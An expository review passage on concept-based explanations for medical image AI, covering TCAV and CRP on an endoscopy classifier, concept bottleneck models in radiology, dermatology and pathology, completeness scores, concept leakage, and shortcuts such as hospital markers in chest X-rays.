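In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) applied Grad-CAM, TCAV and CRP to the same model. They trained a ResNet152, a widely used convolutional network, to sort images from endoscopies (examinations of the gut with a camera) into normal and abnormal. They used 9,542 images from a public collection and added 1,000 everyday photographs to the normal class. The model's accuracy was 0.953 on held-out images and 0.880 on 100 images from two other collections.

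The researchers tested two concepts, "polyp" and "instrument". A polyp is a growth on the lining of the gut and a reason to call an image abnormal. Instruments appear in both classes and aren't evidence of either. For each concept, the researchers made 20 pairs of example sets of 45 images each. They balanced the sets so that images of instruments were no more likely to contain polyps than the comparison images.

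In every run, the TCAV score for "polyp" was 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones. The "instrument" concept was not significant, as a clinician would hope.

CRP produced a different result. The researchers used the vectors from TCAV to find the channels most likely to represent instruments, examining the 9 to 12 with the largest weights out of 2,048. In normal images, the heatmaps for the instrument channel lay on the instruments and had positive relevance, so the presence of an instrument seemed to make the model more likely to classify the gut as healthy.

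The researchers then tested this by cutting insertion tubes out of some images, pasting them into images without instruments and running the model again. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 0.943 to 0.783, so the model missed nearly four times as many of them. Accuracy on normal images rose from 0.949 to 0.967. A pasted tube could also lower accuracy by covering diseased tissue or by looking artificial, and pasting in a neutral patch of the same size would help rule this out. But accuracy in both classes changed in the direction expected from the CRP results.

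Storås and colleagues suggest that TCAV may have estimated the direction for "instrument" poorly, and the architecture supports this. They tested the last convolutional layer, after which a ResNet152 only averages each channel and takes a weighted sum. S therefore has the same sign for every image, and each run returns a TCAV score of either 0 or 1. The perfect scores for "polyp" are partly a result of this choice of layer and don't show that the model relied on a polyp in every abnormal image. An insignificant result for "instrument" most likely means that the sign flipped from one set of example images to the next.

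Different instruments may also have shifted the output in opposite directions. CRP linked instruments marked with the number 20 to the abnormal class, and a single vector for all instruments could average out such effects. The study is inconsistent about which images the two methods disagree on. It first contrasts them on normal images, but later states that they disagree only about instruments in abnormal ones.

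Two concept methods can disagree about the same concept in the same model, even when one uses the other's vectors to choose its channels. A statistically insignificant TCAV score is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a concept. A better test is to change the concept in the image and run the model again.

CRP also revealed features beyond the two on the researchers' list. One was the small green inset showing the endoscope's position, which the model used for normal images. Another was a channel for black edges and text, which was highly relevant to the abnormal class. The team had already cropped the images to remove black edges because early experiments suggested that the model reacted to them.

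Five experienced gastroenterologists reviewed the explanations. Three viewed the TCAV scores favorably and two viewed the CRP heatmaps favorably, but several found the heatmaps too complex for clinical use. One thought the TCAV scores were useful for checking whether the model attends to the right patterns, although TCAV was the method that had missed the instruments. The researchers concluded that the explanations were not ready for the clinic but could help model developers.

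### Putting the concepts inside the model

A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by making the concepts part of the computation. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), one network, g, turns the image x into a short list of concept scores, and a second, usually much smaller model, f, turns those scores into a diagnosis:

diagnosis = f(g(x))

In a concept bottleneck model, one model predicts concepts from the image, and a second uses only those concepts to make the final prediction. Researchers used this design to recognize faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revisited the design with modern networks and tested it on 36,369 knee X-ray observations from 4,172 patients. The task was to grade osteoarthritis, and the concepts were ten findings that radiologists had graded, including narrowing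 of the joint space, bone spurs and sclerosis (hardened bone).

They compared three ways of training the two parts. In the independent scheme, g learns to predict the radiologists' concept labels from the image, while f learns to predict the grade from the radiologists' labels. The two parts meet only when the model is in use, and f then receives g's imperfect scores. The sequential scheme trains g first and then trains f on g's scores, so f can adapt to g's errors. The joint scheme trains both at once by minimizing

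Σᵢ [ L_Y( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ Σⱼ L_C( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ ) ]

where yᵢ is the true grade of image i, cᵢⱼ is its label for concept j, L_Y and L_C measure the errors, and λ sets how much the concept errors count. With λ near zero, the model is an ordinary network whose middle layer happens to have ten values. With a very large λ, it behaves like the sequential version.

Koh and colleagues ran the same comparison on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing color. The knee errors below are root mean square errors on a four-point scale from 0 to 3, and the bird errors are the share of photographs assigned to the wrong species.

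| Model | Knee grade error | Bird species error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also learns the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On knees, the CBMs performed slightly better than the ordinary network. The network in the last row learned to predict the concepts as an extra task, but its final prediction didn't have to pass through them. It came close to the best CBMs on knees and beat all of them on birds, so the additional labels, rather than the bottleneck, probably account for much of the gain on knees. A fair test of how a bottleneck affects performance should give the unconstrained model the same concept labels, which many comparisons don't do.

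The ten knee concepts came from a clinical list of 18 in the data. The team dropped the other eight, including bone cysts and calcium deposits in the cartilage, because at least 95% of the training X-rays didn't show them. Keeping them had lowered the accuracy of the grades. Dropping them makes sense for training, but the explanation for a patient with a bone cyst can't mention the cyst.

A bottleneck can also reduce reliance on shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the joint CBM misclassified 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appeared on many backgrounds and the background predicted it poorly. The researchers warn that the benefit depends on the concepts and the shortcut. It may be smaller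 for hospital images. If the sickest patients get portable X-rays, a portable film predicts the concept of effusion as well as the diagnosis of pneumonia, and the network that scores the concepts can learn the same shortcut.

### Correcting a concept

A clinician who disagrees with a concept score can overwrite it, and the model then recomputes the diagnosis. Take an invented CBM with

severe arthritis = σ(−3 + 2·(narrow joint space) + 2·(bone spur))

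and scores of 0.9 for the narrow joint space and 0.8 for the spur. The output is 0.60. If a radiologist recognizes the supposed spur as an artifact and sets its score to 0, the output falls to 0.23. A heatmap offers nothing comparable to edit.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's scores with the recorded readings, most of which came from a single radiologist. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent version improved the most, because its second part had been trained on radiologists' labels. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the others.

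Corrections are harder when concepts depend on one another. *TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a model that compares two MRI scans of a brain tumor and assigns one of four categories of treatment response. The network estimates the tumor's volume and a two-dimensional measure of its size on both scans. Fixed formulas from the clinical criteria then compute the percentage changes and check them against thresholds. If the estimated volume goes from 10 to 15 cubic centimeters, the 50% increase exceeds the 40% threshold for progression. A clinician who corrects the second volume to 12 doesn't need to change anything else, because the software recomputes the increase as 20% and removes the progression flag. The model's accuracy was modest, with an average F1 score of 0.48 over the four categories. This score combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect model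 scores 1. Tarek and colleagues place the result within the range of published models without a bottleneck.

Changing concepts can also show whether the diagnosis uses them. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) describes a newer system that grades knee arthritis from named findings. When evidence on joint space was withheld, the share of the most severe cases that the system recognized fell from 88% to 0%, and the share for the next grade down fell from 76% to 19%. Doctors define those grades largely by the loss of joint space, so the system should depend on this evidence.

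### Recent systems in three specialties

For chest X-rays, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, use 11 concepts:

- unremarkable
- mass
- nodular disease
- irregular hilum or mediastinum (the central structures of the chest)
- pneumonitis
- consolidation
- opacities
- infection
- pleural disease
- enlarged heart
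- absent lung markings

A radiologist specified which findings each of six diagnostic labels can produce and how strongly. The model estimates how likely each combination of diagnoses is to cause the findings, then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the findings to the diagnoses. On a set of 40,083 X-rays split for training and testing, it reached an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.683 for an ordinary network of the same type as its concept network.

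That gap probably overstates the benefit of the bottleneck. Software extracted both the concept labels and the diagnoses from the same written reports by matching phrases, so the two are linked through the radiologist's wording as well as through the disease. "Infection" is also closer to a diagnosis than to something visible on an X-ray. The ordinary network learned without the concept labels, unlike the one in the last row of the table above.

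A version that learned all the links from the data scored 0.763. It linked pneumothorax to "unremarkable", which makes no clinical sense. The radiologist's table makes the explanations more plausible by ruling out such links, but it can't show what in the images or reports produced those links.

The concept labels took little work to produce. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) describes an earlier version with 17 concepts, which a radiologist listed in about 20 minutes. Software then labeled the X-rays from their reports. Some other systems extract even the list of concepts from text.

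In dermatology, *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2025) describes a way to classify mole photographs without training a bottleneck. Existing vision-language models, which measure how well an image matches a piece of text, score each photograph against a list of dermoscopic concepts compiled by medical experts or a language model. Concepts that score above a threshold go into a text prompt, and a language model outputs "melanoma" or "nevus" (an ordinary mole). A clinician can correct a concept by editing the text.

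The best combinations improved on a conventional CBM's balanced accuracy (the average of the percentages of melanomas and ordinary moles classified correctly) by 8%, 1.5% and 5% on three public collections. The 1.5% gain was measured on only 320 test images and could easily be chance, and the best combination of models varied across collections. Matching images directly to diagnosis names, without concepts, gave worse results. But that method is a weaker baseline than a network trained on the diagnoses, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using concepts. The language model also makes the last step harder to inspect than a short weighted sum would be.

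Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) suit pathology because pathologists already grade many tumors by named features. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) gives the example of prostate cancer, where a CBM could score fused, poorly formed and cribriform (sieve-like) glands and compute the grade from those scores. It recommends comparing the concept scores with experts' annotations, allowing for how much the experts disagree, and checking that the scores hold up across hospitals and scanners.

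*ConceptM³oE* (2026) describes a working model for brain tumors. For one low-grade tumor, the model gave high scores to GFAP, a protein found in the brain's supporting cells, and to Rosenthal fibers, thick protein deposits. It gave low scores to cell density, cell division and dead tissue. A neuropathologist agreed that these findings fit the diagnosis. On another slide, the model gave the nerve-cell protein synaptophysin a score of only 0.023, although a high score would be expected from textbook descriptions, and still got the diagnosis right. The tumor may have been atypical, or the score may have been wrong. The developers chose only correctly classified slides for these case studies, so the cases can't show whether the concepts also look sensible when the diagnosis is wrong.

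### When a score doesn't match its name

The design of a CBM guarantees that its diagnosis comes from the listed scores. Tarek and colleagues state formally that, in their model, the image has no further influence on the output once the bottleneck values are fixed. They add that this doesn't make the values accurate. The guarantee extends to the explanation only if each score measures the concept it is named for.

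Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, trained CBMs on mammograms, with BI-RADS concepts such as the shape and margin of a mass, and gave the models concept labels for only a few patients. Averaged over runs with labels for 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% of patients, a standard CBM separated malignant from benign masses with an AUROC of 0.819, but its average AUROC for the concepts was 0.585, not far above chance. The diagnosis was fairly accurate, but the concept scores it was based on were poor measures of the concepts they were named after, so a radiologist who read them as an explanation would have been misled.

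Ma and Gilhuijs improved the scores by giving the model data on how often each concept occurs in benign and malignant cases. With labels for 10% of patients, the AUROC for the concepts of masses rose from 0.619 to 0.741, and the AUROC for the diagnosis was 0.825, close to that of a model without a bottleneck. The method saves less labelling than these results suggest, because the frequencies came from the concept labels of the training patients, and a hospital would need to get them from another source.

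Koh and colleagues found the same problem when they set λ to 0.01 in the joint knee model. Replacing the model's concept scores with the radiologists' readings made its grades slightly less accurate. The second part of the model had learned to rely on scores that differed from the findings they were named after. Such scores can also carry extra information about the diagnosis, which is called leakage.

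A concept score that predicts its label well can still reproduce errors in the label. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, examined SkinCon, a widely used set of skin images with concept labels. Within the same disease, annotators marked erythema (redness) far less often on dark skin than on light skin, with an odds ratio of 0.17. At that ratio, if they marked it in half of the images of light skin, they would mark it in about 15% of the images of dark skin. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so annotators may have missed some of it. A concept model trained on these labels reproduced the pattern on new images. Its "erythema" score partly reflects whether an annotator would have noticed redness, so it may be low in the same cases where a clinician overlooks redness on dark skin.

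### Use outside research

The CBMs for knees, chests, breasts and skin are research prototypes. Their developers tested them on images from research collections and measured the gains from correcting concepts in simulations where the software already had the right answers. Radiologists correcting concepts under time pressure would miss some errors and introduce others.

The closest thing to a product is HistoMapr-Breast, an application for reading breast biopsies that Šimko describes in *Concept-Driven Explainability Methods for AI in Medical Diagnostics*. It measures 18 features and translates them into pathologists' terms. A "Why?" button shows which features contributed to a classification, their weights and the model's confidence. The application shows that concept explanations can fit into software for pathologists, but not that hospitals use them routinely.

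TCAV and CRP are easier to adopt because they work on networks that are already trained and don't have to appear on a clinician's screen. A company could use them during development and then sell a product that displays only a score, so users couldn't tell from the product whether anyone had tested its concepts.

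## What happens when the concept set is incomplete

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) whose concept set lacks a useful feature may become less accurate. Or it may stay accurate because the missing information leaks into the scores of the listed concepts, so that the score for "pigment network" depends on more than the pigment network. The developer may also add an unnamed channel that carries information from the image to the diagnosis without using the concepts. Ordinary tests reveal only the loss of accuracy, because a model with leakage or an unnamed channel can perform well while its explanation omits part of what it uses.

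### Scoring completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for how much of a trained model's performance a concept set can recover:

completeness = (accuracy through the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

The score is 1 if the concepts recover all of the model's above-chance accuracy and 0 if they recover none of it. To measure how accurate the model is when it has only the concepts to work from, Yeh and colleagues compute concept scores from one layer of the model. They train a small network to turn those scores back into values for that layer, then run the rest of the model, unchanged, on the result.

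Yeh and colleagues give the extreme example of a model whose output depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even. Each feature is as likely to be present as absent, so someone who knows all but one of them can only guess the output. Omitting a single feature therefore lowers completeness from 1 to 0.

In a more typical case, an invented skin clinic photographs moles, half of which are malignant. Irregular pigment matches the diagnosis 70% of the time, appearing in 70% of malignant moles and 30% of benign ones. Staff often draw an ink mark beside moles that worry them, and the mark matches the diagnosis 80% of the time. Among moles with the same diagnosis, pigment and ink are independent. The concept set includes pigment but not ink.

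Pigment alone allows 70% accuracy. Pigment and ink together allow 80%, the same as ink alone, because ink is more often correct whenever the two disagree. The completeness of the pigment concept is therefore (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.67.

The most accurate model follows the ink in every case, and pigment never changes its diagnosis, so pigment does not account for two-thirds of the model's behavior. Pigment scores well because it predicts many of the same labels. It matches the model's own diagnoses only 62% of the time, so a score for agreement with the model would be (0.62 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.24.

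Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that a score based on accuracy doesn't show whether the concepts capture all the relevant information in the image. They divide the information the concepts provide about the diagnosis by the information the concepts and the image provide together. At the skin clinic, pigment provides 0.12 bits and pigment with ink provides 0.35 bits, which gives a completeness of 0.33. This is half the earlier figure because accuracy ignores changes in confidence. A mole with irregular pigment has a 70% chance of being malignant, but the chance is 90% with an ink mark and 37% without one.

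In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) examine how closely any function of the concept values could reproduce the model's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. They study methods that discover concepts automatically, using an encoder that turns a layer's values into concept values and a decoder that turns them back. They prove that the smallest achievable error in reproducing the outputs is at most the decoder's reconstruction error times a constant, which measures how steeply the output can change with the layer's values. For example, if the constant is 3 and the reconstruction error is 0.02, the concepts can reproduce the outputs to within 0.06 on average. The guarantee applies to the collection of images used to measure the errors. It covers only the concept values, not the names people give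 the discovered concepts, which can still be wrong.

### When the model loses accuracy

Researchers rarely know whether a real concept set is complete. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) therefore built synthetic benchmarks in which they chose the rule that determines the label. In one, a model sorts pictures of robots into two types by their body parts. The robots' feet are either pointy or flat, and each shape comes in five variants, but the training pictures contained only six of the ten.

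The researchers gave one CBM the concept "foot shape", as in the true rule. They gave another a separate concept for each of the six foot variants in the training pictures, which is what annotators might list if they had seen only those pictures. In the test set, 40% of the robots had one of four new variants. All six foot concepts were false for these robots, so the concepts couldn't show whether their feet were pointy or flat.

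An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy. The CBM with the true concepts started at 84.5% and rose to 92.0% after the researchers corrected every concept error. With the incomplete set, correction raised the CBM's accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7%, still below the ordinary network, because the researchers couldn't correct a concept that wasn't on the list. This CBM was correct for only 77% of robots with new feet, compared with 92% of the others.

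A radiology department could run into the same problem if some of its patients have a variant of a finding that never appeared at the hospital that supplied the training data. The model's overall accuracy would not show how badly it performs on those patients. But the lost accuracy is at least measurable, which gives a developer a reason to look for what is missing.

### How a correct concept can hide a shortcut

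Many CBMs pass a graded concept score to the diagnosis step, such as 0.9 or 0.6. Researchers call this a soft concept, and they call it a hard concept if the model first converts the score to yes or no. A soft score leaves room for leakage. Suppose the skin clinic's CBM produces these scores for irregular pigment:

| Pigment | Ink mark | Pigment score | Concept shown | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
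| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | Present | Malignant |
| Yes | No | 0.6 | Present | Benign |
| No | Yes | 0.4 | Absent | Malignant |
| No | No | 0.1 | Absent | Benign |

With a threshold of 0.5, the displayed concept is correct in every row. A nonlinear diagnosis step can still detect the ink mark from the concept's score, by treating 0.9 and 0.4 as malignant and 0.6 and 0.1 as benign. The CBM is then 80% accurate, although the concept alone would give only 70%. A diagnosis step with a single cutoff can also use some of this leaked information, and moving its cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25 raises its accuracy to 75%.

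At another clinic, where ink marks are unrelated to disease, this CBM's accuracy falls to 50%, even though the concepts it displays are still correct for every patient. A CBM that used only pigment would still be right 70% of the time there, if pigment predicts malignancy equally well at both clinics.

Leakage can also make corrections misleading. Suppose a dermatologist at the first clinic sees a mole with irregular pigment and no ink, and clicks "confirm" to agree that the pigment is irregular. The software replaces 0.6 with 1. If the diagnosis step treats 1 like 0.9, the diagnosis changes from benign to malignant even though the dermatologist agreed with the displayed concept. If the dermatologist confirmed the concept for every patient, the model's accuracy would fall from 80% to 70%.

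*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the usual formal definitions. Task leakage occurs when a concept's score contains more information about the diagnosis than the concept's true label does. Leakage between concepts occurs when the score contains more information about another concept than the true label does. The pigment label provides 0.12 bits about the diagnosis and the pigment score provides 0.35, so about two-thirds of the score's information about the diagnosis is leakage. Real models often represent each concept with many continuous values, and researchers can only estimate these quantities for them. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classifies leakage as a form of shortcut learning.

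### The experiments that established leakage

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that soft scores can leak information about the label even if the network that produces them is never trained on the task. They trained a CBM to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed every 4 and 5 from the images, so both concepts were always false and should have allowed only 50% accuracy, but the CBM reached 69%.

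The scores were useful because they depended on how closely each digit resembled a 4 or a 5. The scores therefore arranged the digits roughly along the main direction in which their images vary, and position along that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

In a second test, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent features and labeled each case by whether at least two were positive. Predicting the label from the true values of two of the features gave an AUROC of 0.875. A CBM with soft scores for the same two features, trained jointly on concepts and labels, reached 0.999. Each of its two scores predicted the omitted feature with an AUROC of about 0.75.

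Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found a similar effect in the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. They trained CBMs with only one of the ten concepts at a time. Predicting the arthritis grade from the recorded reading of a single concept gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained CBMs that supposedly used the same single concept had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, not much worse than the 0.42 with all ten. CBMs that learned the concept first and the grade afterward had errors of 0.56 to 0.76, much closer to the errors from the recorded readings.

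An incomplete concept set makes leakage more useful to a model, but leakage can also occur when the set is complete. Havasi and colleagues trained CBMs to identify bird species from a concept set that was complete for the task. A jointly trained model with soft concepts and very little weight on concept errors identified 82.1% of the birds correctly, but got all 112 concepts right, a strict standard, for only 0.1% of them. With hard concepts, the figures were 79.5% and 68.0%.

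Skirzyński and colleagues used a simple test for leakage that needs no new labels. They rounded each of the model's concept scores to yes or no and measured accuracy again. Rounding leaves the displayed concepts unchanged, so any loss of accuracy must come from removing extra information in the scores. They applied the test to models whose concepts or concept labels came from software, such as a list of concepts written by a language model. Accuracy dropped by about as much as it did when they substituted the true concept labels. With the language model's list, substituting the true labels lowered a CBM's accuracy from 72.7% to 64.1%. They saw the same kind of drop on two real datasets.

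This matters for medical CBMs that get their concepts from language models or extract concept labels from reports. A hospital could run the test on its own patients if the software gives it access to the concept scores.

### Hard concepts

Converting concept scores to yes or no before the diagnosis step removes the leak in the mole example. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts contained no information about the label. Soft (unconverted) scores still gave high accuracy, while hard (yes-or-no) scores reduced it to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

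Hard concepts have limits, though. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together convey a lot about an image. Thresholding also doesn't correct errors caused by a shortcut in the concept network itself.

An incomplete concept set mainly lowers accuracy. Some of the loss comes from the missing concepts and some from predicting each concept separately, which allows impossible combinations such as an animal with both fur and scales. Havasi and colleagues addressed the second problem by predicting the concepts one after another, taking earlier predictions into account. Accuracy on bird species rose from 79.5% to 81.7%, close to the best soft model, but training took about five times as much computing time as for a soft model.

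*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) keeps graded values but tries to limit the information they carry. During training, an extra component predicts each concept's internal values from that concept's label alone. The more accurate the prediction, the less other information the values can carry. However, diseased areas with the same "present" label vary in size and severity, so a strict limit would also remove legitimate detail.

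### Residual channels

A residual channel, or side channel, carries extra values from the image to the diagnosis step alongside the concepts:

diagnosis = f(concept scores, extra values)

According to Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), the channel makes up for an incomplete concept set but lets unexplained information affect the diagnosis. If the channel worked ideally at the skin clinic, the pigment score would reflect only pigment, and the ink mark would affect the diagnosis through the channel instead.

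Adding an unnamed channel doesn't guarantee that the channel will capture the omitted information or that each named score will reflect only its own feature. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed value to a model that named two of three features, hoping the value would represent the third. It did so inconsistently across training runs, and the named scores still contained information about other features.

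Havasi and colleagues obtained a cleaner division by combining a channel with hard concepts. They withheld some concepts from training and let the channel learn up to 100 unnamed yes-or-no features. Accuracy matched that of the leaky soft models. When they made predictions without the channel, by averaging over its likely values, accuracy fell to that of a model with no channel. The difference measures how much the model depends on information outside the concept set. At the skin clinic, accuracy would fall from 80% to 70% without the channel, and the developer would learn that something important was missing but not that it was ink.

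Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because concept sets are normally incomplete and doctors won't accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for interpretability. The proposed alternative, "benign leakage", has the model keep all the information the concepts lack but store it apart from the values a user edits. To encourage this, training adds a penalty for errors that remain after every concept is set to its true value.

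The main test used only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A CBM trained to have little leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, and one with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3%. The two models scored the concepts almost equally accurately, with AUROCs of 0.939 and 0.937. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted values for each species, compared with 4.5 for two copies of the low-leakage model with different random starting points. When the model with unnamed values was trained without the extra penalty, it shared only 2.0 with the low-leakage model.

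These results are good evidence that a model with an unnamed channel can still respond sensibly to corrections, but not that the channel contains anything medically valid. Examining the five largest weights also reveals little about the combined influence of 500 smaller ones, which must be considerable if those values raise accuracy by 26 percentage points. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a problem for neural networks in general. But they are a central concern for a clinical model, because the unnamed values could represent a subtle sign of cancer or the make of the scanner, and the concept explanation would look the same.

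Giving the diagnosis step more information than the listed concepts doesn't always help. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three architectures that do this. With the incomplete foot concepts and perfect corrections, none outperformed the ordinary network. In one, a probe could read the shape of unfamiliar feet from the internal values with 99% accuracy. But these values represented unfamiliar feet differently from familiar ones, and the diagnosis step made little use of the information.

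### Learning extra concepts

A developer can also give the additional information a more concept-like form. In *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wang, Hou and Chen (2024) give each known clinical concept its own small component that extracts the relevant features from the image, then add components for unknown concepts. A text description guides the score for each known concept, while each unknown concept has a list of numbers that the model learns during training. The model uses all the scores to make the diagnosis and can show where in the image each one comes from.

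The model reached an AUROC of 0.940 for diagnosis on mole photographs labeled with the seven-point checklist, 0.884 on breast ultrasound and 0.905 on lung nodules in CT scans. Wang and colleagues report that the added concepts narrow the performance gap with ordinary networks. But a label like "unknown concept 3" doesn't describe the concept, so a clinician would have to work out its meaning from highlighted regions. That might work for ink, but not for a signal without a location, such as scanner noise.

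In a later version with the same title, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) instead draw the additional concepts from a bank they built from medical literature. This gives each added concept a medical basis and probably makes it easier to understand. It also narrows the search, because a bank of diagnostic findings is unlikely to include a shortcut such as a hospital's label. If the model relies on such a shortcut, the best match in the bank could be a real finding that happens to occur in the same patients.

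### Adding guideline context

Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) present MedCBR, a system for breast ultrasound and mammography, in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*. They argue that findings such as an indistinct margin don't fully determine a diagnosis, because radiologists also consider how findings combine and what guidelines recommend.

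MedCBR computes a cancer score and a set of concept scores from the same image features. A language model then writes an explanation from these scores and an excerpt from the BI-RADS guideline. The cancer score doesn't pass through the concepts, so MedCBR isn't a concept bottleneck model. In the team's tests, adding a bottleneck lowered the AUROC from 0.935 to 0.918 on ultrasound and from 0.824 to 0.818 on mammograms. The full MedCBR system reached 0.942 and 0.840.

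The written explanation can be convincing even if the concepts had no part in the diagnosis. The language model never receives the image features that produced the cancer score, yet it is instructed to interpret how each concept contributes to the decision, which it cannot observe. If an artifact raised the score, the language model could only discuss the listed concepts. It might point out that they don't fit the diagnosis, which would be a useful warning. In a test on birds, it did note conflicts between the predicted concepts and the field guide.

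A radiologist rated the explanations for 20 randomly chosen cases from each type of imaging. On ultrasound, MedCBR scored 95% for interpreting individual concepts, 98% for combining them and 86% for assigning the right BI-RADS category for the findings. These ratings measure how well the text follows clinical reasoning, and they can be high even when the diagnoses are inaccurate. MedGemma, a general medical model that received the image and the guideline, scored 99% to 100% on all three measures but detected only 35% of the cancers, compared with 82.5% for MedCBR.

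### Why high completeness is weak reassurance

A concept set can recover nearly all of a model's accuracy and still leave out features the model relies on. Completeness measures how well someone could predict the labels from the concepts, but the model may be predicting the same labels from something else.

Suppose staff at the skin clinic ink almost every mole with irregular pigment, so that pigment and ink agree in 95% of photographs, regardless of the diagnosis. The model still relies only on ink and is 80% accurate. Pigment now matches the diagnosis 77% of the time, so its completeness is 0.27 / 0.3 = 0.90. Ink determines every prediction, but the score is still high without it because pigment usually matches ink. The model could fail completely at a clinic with different marking habits.

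Leakage can raise the score further. In the earlier table, the soft pigment score recovers all of the model's 80% accuracy, which gives a completeness of 1, while the thresholded concept gives 0.67. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating a large difference of this kind as a reason to revise the concept set with experts. Yeh and colleagues warn that if automatically discovered concepts are highly complete but make no sense to people, the model may rely on features that are hard to explain.

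A missing concept can also matter a lot to a few patients without lowering average accuracy much. If a model is 90% accurate, chance is 50%, and a chest tube decides the result in 2% of X-rays, leaving out the tube lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points. If the other concepts cover everything else, completeness is still at least 0.38 / 0.40 = 0.95.

How well a model predicts from concepts can change sharply from one collection of images to another. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of CBMs trained on skin images. Their accuracy fell from 75–78% to 62–66% on a collection with more varied skin tones and uncommon diseases. On white blood cells, one CBM's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 37.4% when the stain and equipment changed, partly because cell bodies looked pink instead of blue. Another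 architecture was still 75% accurate on the same images. He and colleagues didn't calculate completeness, but a completeness score from the original images would not have predicted these losses.

Completeness scores are therefore more informative when calculated with thresholded concepts and on images from several hospitals. At a clinic where ink matches the diagnosis only 60% of the time and pigment still matches it 70% of the time, the score would be 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. A score above 1 means the concepts could predict the disease better than the model does, which is strong evidence that the model relies on something else.

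## Models that read scanners, hospitals and care processes

Researchers have found trained models that respond to chest drains, ink on the skin and the noise pattern of a particular scanner. Some studies show only that a model encodes the hospital or the device. Stronger evidence comes from studies that change such a feature, or how often it coincides with disease in the training data, and measure the effect on the diagnosis.

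### Hospitals and treatments in X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested how well networks for detecting pneumonia perform at new hospitals in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions, including 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center in the United States. The networks identified the hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, according to *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations* (Wu, Witschey and colleagues, 2026).

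That figure shows encoding. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes evidence that a pneumonia model also relied on the hospital's identity. The model inferred it from laterality markers, the letters technicians place in the picture to show left or right.

A model can use a hospital's identity to predict pneumonia if the disease is more common at one hospital than at another. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, of which 300 from A and 20 from B show pneumonia. A model gives every X-ray from A the same high score and every X-ray from B the same low one, without using anything in the lungs. About 94% of the pneumonia cases come from A, compared with 42% of the other X-rays, so the model's AUROC is 0.76 across both hospitals (counting ties as half). Its AUROC is 0.5 within either hospital, because every X-ray there gets the same score.

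Comparing the pooled AUROC with the AUROC at each hospital can therefore expose this kind of shortcut. The pneumonia finding came from similar subgroup comparisons, combined with attribution maps. Neither method changes the image, so a more direct test of whether the hospital marker, a nonmedical feature, affects the score would be to replace it with another hospital's marker and run the model again.

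Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used matching to study hip X-rays in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. Matching pairs each patient who has a fracture with one who doesn't but is similar in other recorded respects, such as age or the scanner used. A model then can't use those variables to tell the two groups apart. Wu and colleagues report that matching on patient and hospital-process variables lowered the model's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.52.

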